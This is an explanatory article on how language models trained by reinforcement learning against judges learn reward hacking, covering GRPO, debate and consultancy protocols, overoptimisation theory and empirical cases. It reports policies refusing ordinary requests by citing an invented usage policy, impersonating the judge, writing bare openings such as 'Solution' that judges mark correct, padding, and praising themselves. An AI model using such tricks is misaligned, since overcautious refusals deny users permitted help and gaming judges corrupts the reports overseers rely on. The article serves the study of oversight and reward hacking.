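# Alien and human-understandable strategies in language models trained against a judge

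## Policies, judges and oversight protocols

In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what received the highest rewards. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing and has learned from examples how to answer questions. For many tasks, the reward comes from a judge, which is a person or, more often, a second model that reads and rates each answer. The model in training learns whatever the judge rewards. Much of this is clear writing and sound reasoning, but the model also learns strategies that raise the judge's rating without improving the answer, and some of these strategies make no sense to a human reader.

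### Training by reward

The model being trained is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that chooses an action in a given situation. A language model's actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token, draws one, and repeats this until the answer ends. Training changes those probabilities by changing the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute them.

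Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure in three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model to predict those preferences. Finally, the first model writes answers, the second rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make highly rated answers more probable.

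The shift takes little arithmetic. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used a common algorithm called GRPO, in which the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt (eight, in their case) and the judge gives each answer *i* a score *r*ᵢ. The algorithm compares each score with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*)) / std(*r*)

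*A*ᵢ is the *advantage* of answer *i*. Suppose a judge that scores answers from 0 to 9 gives the eight answers 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation is about 1.4, so the best answer has an advantage of about 2.1 and the worst about −1.4. The algorithm makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and the tokens of below-average answers less probable, and it limits the size of each step. The policy then writes eight answers to another prompt.

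Every token in an answer receives the same advantage. The algorithm has no information about which sentence led to the score of 8, so it reinforces a good argument and an incidental flourish in the same answer equally. Only repetition over many groups separates them. Lambert explains that learning from examples is different because a developer supplies the wanted text token by token, whereas a reward only marks one whole answer as better than another.

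### Where the reward comes from

For some tasks, a program can supply the reward by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or by running code against tests. No such program exists for the quality of an essay. Tests also miss some of what developers want from code, such as that other people can maintain it, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton note in a Google DeepMind post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Human raters could judge this work, but they are slow, and a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training a model to predict the human verdict, so that people would need to judge only some of the cases. Developers now mix these sources of reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a technical report on the language model of that name, describes using a verifier for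 each checkable prompt and, for the others, a model that compares the policy's response with a fixed reference response.

Learned judges come in two main kinds. A *reward model*, in the usual narrow sense, takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that it gives no explicit account of why one response beats another. A *language-model judge* reads the question and the answer under written instructions, often writes some reasoning, and gives a verdict. A person can read that reasoning to look for where a bad verdict went wrong, though the written reasons may not be what produced the verdict.

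The border between reward models and language-model judges is not sharp. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes "generative" models that write a critique and others that use the same token probabilities to produce a number. Liu and colleagues use one term for both reward models and judges. Training needs a number in either case. Liu and colleagues use the judge's expected mark, Σ *x p*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability the judge gives to each mark *x* from 0 to 9. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the paper behind the Google DeepMind post, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) sample the judge's verdict eight times and use the share of favourable votes.

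The judge usually stays fixed while the policy changes. Kenton and Janzer's team used a smaller, less capable model as a frozen judge, to imitate a future in which people or older models supervise stronger ones. One exception is *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, which reports some runs that also trained the judge, on questions with known answers. A frozen judge keeps its systematic errors throughout training, and the policy has many attempts in which to come across them.

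### One question under three protocols

An *oversight protocol* specifies who writes, what the judge sees, and how the verdict becomes reward. According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), its purpose is to use a weaker judge's supervision to produce a training signal for a highly capable AI.

In an invented story, a pilot turns her ship back halfway to a colony. The question is whether she does so because (A) her fuel is running out or (B) she has recognised the voice on the radio. The story supports B. The policy has the full text, but the judge has not read it and depends on what the policy writes and quotes. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) uses science-fiction stories from a reading-comprehension test to create the same kind of gap in access to the text.

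| Protocol | Who writes | What the judge sees | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judging | One policy, which picks A or B itself and gives reasons | The question and that one text | A high score for the text |
| Consultancy | One consultant, which argues for an assigned answer | The question, both answers, and arguments for one of them | The judge's belief in the assigned answer |
| Debate | Two debaters, one for A and one for B | The question, both answers, and arguments for each | The judge's belief in a debater's own answer, at the other's expense |

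Suppose the judge is 70 per cent confident in A, the false answer, and the reward is the judge's confidence in the policy's answer. Under direct judging, a policy that chose A receives 0.7. A consultant assigned A also receives 0.7, although it could not have argued for B. In a debate, the A side receives 0.7 and the B side 0.3, so the B side would get a higher reward by finding the quotation that would change the verdict.

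Experiments use different formulas to create much the same incentive. Kenton and Janzer's team gave one player *r* and the other 1 − *r*. The Anthropic project used the difference between the judge's logits for "A" and "B" (the raw scores a model converts into probabilities), making it positive for the winner and negative for the loser. Michael and colleagues had people play the game and scored each debater by log₂ of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. In the example, this gives about −0.51 to the A side and −1.74 to the B side.

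Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a baseline for debate. A coin flip decides which answer the consultant defends, and the judge can ask the consultant questions. The consultant may write twice as much per turn as a single debater, so that the judge reads the same amount in both games. They describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training from human feedback. If human raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, such training may teach a model only to sound truthful. Consultancy creates the worst case deliberately by making the consultant argue for the false answer half of the time.

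In the debate game of Irving and colleagues, two agents each state an answer, take turns making statements, and leave the decision to a judge. Their hope rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they treat as an empirical matter for any particular setting. They also give a mathematical analogy. Let *H* be a judge that can carry out only quick (polynomial-time) checks on a question *q*. Under direct judging, the policy succeeds if there is some text *x* that passes the check:

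∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*)

In a debate of two turns, *x* must pass whatever reply *y* the opponent finds:

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*)

Direct judging can solve problems in NP, whose solutions can be checked quickly. Debate with optimal play and enough turns can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is much larger. In the theorem, one can choose a suitable judge *H* for each problem, but a developer has to use the judge that exists. If that judge makes systematic errors, any text *x* that exploits one of them also passes.

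Debate can work without assigned sides. In the mathematics game of Kenton and Janzer's team, one player writes a solution of its choice and a critic argues that it is wrong. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers keep only the first player's opening answer after training. The critic's purpose is to make the reward more accurate. When sides are assigned, there is no freely chosen answer to improve, so experimenters instead measure how often the judge's final decision is correct.

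Papers use the word "consultancy" in different senses. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) keeps the original sense, in which each consultant is told which of two statements to defend. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy*, a progress report on training by debate, applies the name to any run with a single proposer, which picks its own answer. *When does debate help a weak judge* likewise pairs "one-sided consultancy" with a proposer. Kenton and Janzer's team call that arrangement RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. By the definitions in the table it is direct judging, and results from it are weak evidence of what happens when a model must argue for a side it did not choose. A variant called open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the side, falls between the two. The "direct question-answering" of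 Kenton, Siegel and their co-authors is a baseline in which the judge answers without any text from the stronger model, so it is not direct judging.

### What counts as alien

A *judge-fitted strategy* is a way of writing that raises the judge's score without making the answer better. These strategies fall into three grades, according to how well a competent human reader can understand them.

*Unreadable.* The policy answers the question about the pilot with broken words and stray symbols, and the judge gives it full marks. The reader cannot understand the text or explain its score.

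An answer can be readable but unexplained. Suppose a model's answers are in ordinary English but always include a remark about the colour of the ship, and the score drops by two marks whenever someone deletes the remark. A reader understands every word but doesn't know why the judge gives a higher score when the remark is there.

A person would immediately recognise some tricks, such as an answer claiming that experts have already confirmed it. Real policies have used similar tricks. One that Liu and colleagues trained refused requests by citing a usage policy it had made up, then declared the refusal appropriate. Another, in the mathematics game, inserted comments that impersonated the judge.

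Strategies are alien when people cannot read or explain them. A recognisable trick is human-understandable even if it badly corrupts the training, because a person who reads the outputs can spot it and write a rule against it. The boundary depends on the reader and can move. For example, padding is a familiar trick now that people know many judges favour long answers, but it might have looked like an unexplained quirk before anyone noticed that preference.

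Strangeness alone does not make a strategy alien either. Irving and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which plays Go far better than people do. A weaker player who sees one of its moves cannot judge the move's quality. The move may baffle that player, but it helps to win the game, which is what the program is meant to do. Similarly, a terse proof in unfamiliar notation is not alien if it is valid.

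### Legible, correct, honest

A text is *legible* if a person can follow and check it in reasonable time, *correct* if its answer is true, and *honest* if it reports what its writer believes. People tend to treat these as the same property, perhaps because a good human explanation usually has all three.

In the story of the pilot, an answer can be legible, honest or correct without being all three. A consultant assigned A, the wrong answer, can write a paragraph about fuel gauges, with real quotations, that a judge can follow line by line. That paragraph is legible, but its conclusion is false. A policy that misreads the story and faithfully reports its misreading is honest but wrong. A consultant assigned B by a coin flip defends the correct answer even if the same model, asked directly, would have answered A. In that case, its text is correct but not honest.

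In the mathematics game, the judge assesses only the final answer, and Kenton and Janzer's team acknowledge that a model could reach a correct answer by flawed steps. Their accuracy figures therefore measure only whether the final answer matches the known solution.

Honesty is the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on what a model believes as well as what it writes. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* gives this as the reason for tracking the accuracy of proposals, although truthfulness or honesty would have been the preferred measure. Some protocols do not require honesty from every participant. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that it may lie, provided that the solver's first answer is correct and aligned.

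## Why optimisation against a judge finds strategies that people would not choose

A judge's score for an answer *y* is the sum of the answer's true quality *q* and the judge's error *e*:

*r*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) + *e*(*y*)

Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge overrates one by a mark and underrates the other by a mark. GRPO uses only the scores, so it makes the overrated answer more probable. The policy can then raise its score by writing the kind of answer that the judge overrates. This happens only when the judge's errors differ between answers. If the judge gives every answer two marks too many, GRPO trains the same policy as it would with an exact judge, because it subtracts the group's mean score.

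*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) further divides the error into random noise and biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers that claim to be good. Averaging several verdicts reduces noise that changes from one verdict to the next, but it doesn't remove a bias, which training can keep exploiting throughout the run.

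### Selection and error

Choosing high scores means choosing positive errors, even when the judge has no bias. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the size of the effect when quality and error are independent and normally distributed. If both average zero, the expected quality of an answer with score *r* is

E[*q* | *r*] = *r* × Var(*q*) / (Var(*q*) + Var(*e*))

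If the quality of answers and the judge's error vary equally, an answer that scores two marks above average is, on average, one mark better than average, and the other mark comes from error.

In this simple case a higher score still means a better answer, but the improvement is smaller than it looks. If either assumption fails, quality can fall while the score rises. Errors may be independent of quality but heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are not very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if quality has a much lighter tail than error, the expected quality of answers above a score threshold falls back to the average of all answers as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

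The error may also depend on the answer's features. Gao and colleagues imagine a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better, so it learns to reward length. Once the policy writes answers longer than any in those data, extra length may keep raising the score without improving the answer.

The dependence can be hard to spot. Kwa and colleagues describe an evaluator that is exact about very good and very bad answers but noisy about average ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, so a routine check for bias would find none. The highest scores still go mostly to average answers, because only these can receive a large positive error.

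### The penalised optimum

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the starting model. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's answers, of log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)). Here π(*y*) is the new policy's probability of writing *y*, and π₀(*y*) is the starting model's. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The policy then maximises

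E[*r*(*y*)] − *b* × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *b* is the strength of the penalty. At the optimum, no small shift of probability from one answer to another can improve the total. That requires *r*(*y*) − *b* log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) to be the same for every answer, and rearranging gives

π\*(*y*) = π₀(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*b*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation. The formula is much older than language models: physicists call it the Boltzmann distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as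 the evidence.

The constant *Z* cancels when one compares two answers:

π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂) = π₀(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₂) × exp((*r*₁ − *r*₂)/*b*)

Because the difference in reward is inside the exponential and the starting probabilities are outside it, a rare answer with a slightly higher score will become more likely than a common one if *b* is small enough. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as *b* approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring answers that the starting model gives nonzero probability.

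### A worked example

Suppose the starting model writes three kinds of answer to a question. Sound answers have a probability of about 0.9 and receive a reward of 0.6. Persuasive wrong answers have a probability of 0.1 and receive 0.8. Odd strings that no person can read have a probability of 0.000001 and receive 1.0. Suppose also that the true qualities of the three kinds are 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The judge then scores sound answers correctly, but overrates persuasive wrong answers and overrates odd strings even more.

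| Penalty *b* | Sound | Persuasive wrong | Odd strings | Average reward | Average quality | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | 0.003% | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| 0.02 | 0.03% | 82% | 18% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | under 0.001% | 0.02% | 99.98% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 13.8 |

Persuasive wrong answers and odd strings are equally common when

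0.1 × exp(0.8/*b*) = 0.000001 × exp(1.0/*b*)

Dividing gives exp(0.2/*b*) = 100,000, so *b* = 0.2/log(100,000), or about 0.017. The same calculation for sound and persuasive answers gives 0.2/log 9, or about 0.091. The gap in reward is 0.2 in both cases, so the difference comes only from the starting probabilities, which keep the odd strings rare until the penalty is about five times weaker.

A language model learns its starting probabilities mostly from text that people wrote, so the tricks it already produces fairly often are ones that people use, such as confident bluffing or a false appeal to authority. Strings that nobody would write start with tiny probabilities. This suggests that training tends to find human-like tricks first and needs stronger optimisation pressure to find alien ones. A person trying to impress the same judge would probably never find the alien strategies, because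 people choose among options that make sense to them. Training can find them because the reward depends only on the judge's score.

That order assumes, among other things, that the judge scores the odd strings higher than the best human-like trick. If both scored 1.0, the exponential term would equal one for every *b*, and odd strings would stay 100,000 times rarer than persuasive answers. So a judge with a maximum score may never push a policy towards alien text if a familiar trick already earns that score.

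The starting probability of one in a million may also be far too high. Kwa and colleagues used a search algorithm to find strings of tokens that an open reward model rated highly. The natural logarithm of the best string's probability under the language model Llama 2-chat was about −1,340, against −13.8 in the example. With the same rewards, that value would lower the crossing point from 0.017 to about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues calculate that a policy using the string 1 per cent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, and their figures imply a gain of only about 0.02 in reward. This is a pessimistic case for alien strategies, because a family of similar strings would be more probable than any single one, but it shows that the crossing point depends heavily on how improbable the winning text is.

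The most important assumption is that training can discover the rare strings. The formula describes the best possible policy, but GRPO reinforces only answers that the policy has written. A run of 1,000 steps, with 1,000 prompts a step and eight answers to each, produces eight million answers. If the policy never changed, about eight of them would be odd strings. Even one would have a large effect within its group, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. An answer that beats seven equal ones has an advantage of √7, or about 2.6, whether the margin is 0.2 or 0.002. A string with a log-probability of −1,340 would never turn up by chance. The policy could reach it only through a series of intermediate texts, each scoring a little better than the last.

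Liu and colleagues saw what looks like such a search. When they trained policies against judges that reason before they score, the marks from a separate, stronger judge rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. They infer that the policies had found an effective strategy after enough exploration. The strategy was the made-up usage policy, which a person can recognise at once, so even a human-like trick may take a long time to find. Policies that began from two other models did less well with it on an outside benchmark, and Liu and colleagues suspect that the starting model explains the difference.

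### Best-of-*n* sampling

A developer can also optimise against a judge without training the policy. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

The divergence from the starting model follows from *n* alone. Rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank *v* of a random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The highest of *n* ranks has probability density *n v*ⁿ⁻¹, and so

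KL = ∫₀¹ *n v*ⁿ⁻¹ log(*n v*ⁿ⁻¹) d*v* = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This gives 1.8 nats for *n* = 16, about 6 for *n* = 1,000 and about 10 for *n* = 60,000. The calculation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that in general the formula is an upper bound.

In the worked example, the probability that sixteen answers include at least one persuasive wrong answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 per cent, so best-of-16 returns a wrong answer about that often. The judge gives every answer of the same kind the same score, and these ties reduce the divergence to 1.4 nats, below the bound of 1.8. Odd strings remain so rare that a developer would need about 690,000 answers for an even chance of seeing one.

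Best-of-*n* and the penalty therefore favour the same kinds of answer in the same order. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant of best-of-*n* in which *n* is random and finds that its divergence is close to the penalised optimum's, within 0.007 nats. Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model, because each training step begins from a policy that earlier steps have changed, whereas best-of-*n* always draws from that model.

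### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how this pressure affects quality. Collecting enough human verdicts would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the "gold" reward. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90 per cent of those comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and then optimised policies from the GPT-3 series against the proxies.

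The proxy score climbed, while the gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score with

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Under best-of-*n*, the peak is at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the policy is no better than at the start. Under reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to *n* = 60,000. The worked example lacks the initial rise because it contains no bad answers that the judge correctly marks down. Real policies start with many such answers, which training also removes.

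Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to higher gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and warned that the curves might not hold for future policies that could.

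These results date from 2022 and concern reward models that output only a number. Later work has found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Liu and colleagues found that quality also rose and then fell with language-model judges that score without reasoning, and that larger judges of this kind only delayed the fall. Both studies still measured quality with a model. Kenton and colleagues instead compared the policy's answers in the mathematics game with known solutions, and accuracy again peaked and then declined while the reward kept rising.

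Policies trained against Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges earned high scores from the stronger gold judge until the end of training, and those scores never turned down. Yet the policies were refusing ordinary requests, a strategy that fooled the gold judge as well as the training judge. A rising gold score is therefore good evidence only if the gold judge does not share the proxy's errors.

Theory does not yet fully explain why quality falls at all. Kwa and colleagues prove that if quality has no upper limit, and quality and error are independent and both light-tailed (extreme values are very rare), then weakening the penalty raises quality indefinitely. The two open reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which seems to contradict the curves of Gao and colleagues. They prefer the explanation that error and quality are not independent in practice, because whatever produces a large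 error also tends to make the answer worse. The odd strings in the worked example have this property.

### Can any fixed reward withstand strong optimisation?

In their Google DeepMind post on debate training, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in any fixed provider of reward, however intelligent, unless developers add something to prevent it. Every policy the team trained directly on a language model's verdicts learned to hack the judge.

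The penalised optimum shows why this is plausible. As the penalty approaches zero, a judge can be right about almost every answer and still produce a bad policy, if the policy can reach one bad answer that scores above all the good ones. A more capable judge gives fewer bad answers such high scores, but one kind is enough to produce a bad policy. Combining judges helps only partly, because averaging removes the errors that differ between them but leaves those they share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) cites shared errors as part of the reason why groups of reward models reduce overoptimisation without ending it.

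The evidence does not show that the hypothesis holds for a judge "however intelligent". Kenton and colleagues used a judge that was less capable than the policy, and Gao and colleagues' proxies were all smaller than the model that supplied the gold score. A program that compares final answers with a key is also a fixed source of reward, and when Kenton and colleagues trained on the answer key, accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing. This is only a partial counterexample, because the reward was also the measure of success and could not detect faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. The hypothesis seems well supported for the language-model judges that developers have tried, but whether it holds for much better ones is an open question. It also allows for additions to the optimisation, so its implications depend heavily on how well those additions work.

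#### The penalty

Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with their largest non-reasoning judge, and all the policies hacked the judge in a similar way. These weights are not comparable with *b* in the worked example, because GRPO rescales the rewards. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given divergence, a penalty raised the policy's proxy score but not its gold score. The penalty's effect on the gold score was like that of stopping training early, though they cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

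A strong enough penalty must stop hacking because it stops the policy from changing, but it also preserves the starting model's faults. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a penalty reduced the share of hacks, and adding a penalty of 0.3 removed that benefit and lowered accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. The penalty fails in a different way if errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues show that a policy can then reach a high average reward by getting an enormous reward on a tiny fraction of answers, while barely diverging from the starting model. This can't happen with a judge that marks from 0 to 9, because no single answer can receive an enormous reward.

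Many developers now train without the penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites large-scale training runs that succeeded without one, and argues that a penalty does not address the underlying problem, because a policy confined to a smaller region still maximises the wrong reward within it.

The path that training takes towards the optimum can affect the final policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of loosening the penalty in stages. One makes the current policy the new reference model after each stage and keeps *b* fixed. The other keeps the original reference and uses *b*/*i* in stage *i*. If every stage reached its optimum, both would produce the same policy, because multiplying by exp(*r*/*b*) *i* times equals multiplying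 once by exp(*ir*/*b*). In practice, resetting the reference worked better, perhaps because it kept the policy close to a region where the reward model had already proved reliable.

#### Early stopping and limited exploration

A developer who stopped training at the peak of the curve would keep the gain and avoid the loss, but the peak is hard to find. The judge's reward is still rising there, so it doesn't show when to stop, and Kenton and colleagues point out that nobody can identify the right moment without ground truth. Gao and colleagues could predict the height of the peak from the size of the proxy, but only because they had a gold reward to fit the curve with.

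Limited exploration provides protection that nobody has to design, because a flaw in the judge does no damage in a run that never finds it. This protection is strongest against alien strategies because they start out so rare. But it is hard to rely on, since longer runs and larger batches weaken it, and the policies trained by Liu and colleagues looked unremarkable for hundreds of steps before they found their trick.

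#### An updated judge

The hypothesis concerns fixed rewards, so the obvious response is to retrain the judge on what the policy has begun to write. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

*R*(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d* + β log *k*)

The gain over a single round is β*d* log *k*. This estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. *WebRL*, a system for training web agents, similarly trains its reward model on the current policy's own attempts. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), the survey that describes WebRL, still lists robustness under sustained optimisation as an open problem.

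Retraining the judge also requires someone to label the new answers correctly. This is easy for an unreadable string, which anyone would mark down. But a persuasive wrong answer may fool the labeller as it fooled the judge, and the retrained judge would then learn the same mistake. Updating the judge is therefore likely to remove alien strategies more reliably than human-like ones.

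## What policies write when a judge scores them directly

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that leading reward models can score gibberish above meaningful reference answers. This does not establish whether a policy would produce such text in ordinary training.

*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports a case from actual training. The agent had to look something up and then take one action, and a language-model judge checked what the agent wrote in that action. The agent learned to fill it with increasingly complex code, which led the judge to accept wrong answers. A programmer might be able to parse this code but could not tell from it why the judge failed, so the case falls between text people can't read and text they can read but whose effect they can't explain. The developers stopped the behavior by adding a general check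 on style.

### Openings with nothing after them

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and replied yes or no. The policy had stopped solving the problems and wrote only an opening, either "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct. Meanwhile, the policy's divergence from the starting model rose sharply.

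This was a good judge by the usual standard. Zhao and colleagues marked 500 answers by hand, and the judge's agreement with their marks was 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They then gave a range of judges five sets of questions with ten responses that had no content, including a blank space and a colon. The 72-billion-parameter judge accepted these responses 67 per cent of the time on average and 91 per cent in the worst case. GPT-4o averaged 15 per cent and Claude 4 averaged 12 per cent, but each had a worst case above 50 per cent.

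Larger judges were not reliably safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, models with 7 to 14 billion parameters best combined accuracy with resistance to the empty responses, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted those responses more often. Having the judge reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the largest model's average acceptance rate from 67 to 51 per cent, but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's from 13 to 40 per cent.

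Hiding the question from the judge worked much better on mathematics. When the largest judge model saw only the response and the reference answer, its acceptance rate on school arithmetic fell from 88 per cent to zero. A judge that sees the question may work out the answer itself, find that it matches the reference, and credit the response with the match. The strategy is alien even though its words are familiar, because nobody could get that explanation from the word "Solution" with nothing after it.

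As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues retrained the judge. They took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 judged answers, had a model write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each. They labelled these sentences as wrong answers and added them to the set. Judges fine-tuned on the enlarged set accepted the ten test strings less than 1 per cent of the time on average, although none of those strings appeared in the added examples. The smaller of the two retrained judges matched GPT-4o in how well it agreed with people.

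The truncated answers explain only part of the retrained judge's low acceptance rate. An earlier judge trained on the original 160,000 examples accepted the strings only 1.1 per cent of the time. The added examples made more difference to the worst case, which was 11.5 per cent for the earlier judge and 2.9 per cent for the retrained judge of the same size. The test also used only ten fixed strings, so it can't rule out that a policy might find another one the judge accepts.

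Some newer judges resist these strings without special training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested fourteen similar patterns on two judges released in 2026. One judge accepted a single symbol on 85 per cent of problems and almost none of the other patterns. The other accepted each pattern on at most 1.5 per cent of problems.

Lyu and colleagues also trained policies to see which of a judge's flaws they would exploit first. The best predictor was how often the starting policy wrote a pattern multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In the 12 main runs where the policy exploited any pattern, this product correctly predicted the first one every time, while the judge's acceptance rate alone did so in six. All of these runs used problems that the policy rarely solved. On such problems, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so GRPO gives it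 about 2.6 times the advantage it would have on easy ones.

The starting rates in this experiment were artificial. Only 19 of the small, 1.5-billion-parameter policy's 174,760 initial responses fitted any of the patterns, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Without this fine-tuning, no policy exploited the judge within 300 training steps. Each pattern that became established in the main runs had first earned at least 234 rewards. At the natural rate, even a judge that accepted every pattern would need more than 8,000 steps to give 234 rewards, although GRPO would shorten this by reinforcing early successes. Zhao and colleagues saw their collapse in an ordinary run, so their policy presumably wrote bare openings more often, or reached them by gradually shortening its answers.

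### Favoured words, padding and self-praise

Judges that mark against a rubric, a written list of criteria, tend to elicit more fluent tricks, and a person can recognise all of the examples here. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes policies that pad their answers to look complete, or repeat the rubric's keywords, for example by claiming to have ensured safety when they have done nothing about it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge.

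Such claims can raise scores substantially. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy learned to assert that its answer was correct, and its answers averaged 0.83 on the rubric. When the researchers told a judge to ignore these assertions and quote supporting text for each criterion, the average fell to 0.42. At one checkpoint, all eight answers received full marks for 41 per cent of the prompts. GRPO learns from score differences between answers to the same prompt, so it could not learn from the rubric score on those prompts.

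Real judges have many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy has found. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by planting one bias at a time. A judge marks each answer normally, and the reward includes a bonus if the answer contains a chosen feature, such as particular words, a fixed format or self-praise. A policy with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. In the instruction-following tasks, this began at about step 116 for favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Early in training, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers and self-praise was less common, so ordinary learning may have made the words more frequent before the policy began to exploit them.

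These planted biases differ in how easily a reader can understand them. Self-praise is a recognisable trick, but a reader who noticed that one word kept appearing could not tell from the answers why it raised the score, and the researchers knew only because they had planted the preference.

Both kinds of trick can also go undetected on a general benchmark. Arena-Hard uses another language model to judge a model's answers against those of a baseline model. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the policy that praised itself scored slightly higher, at 10.5 against 8.5.

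### The invented usage policy

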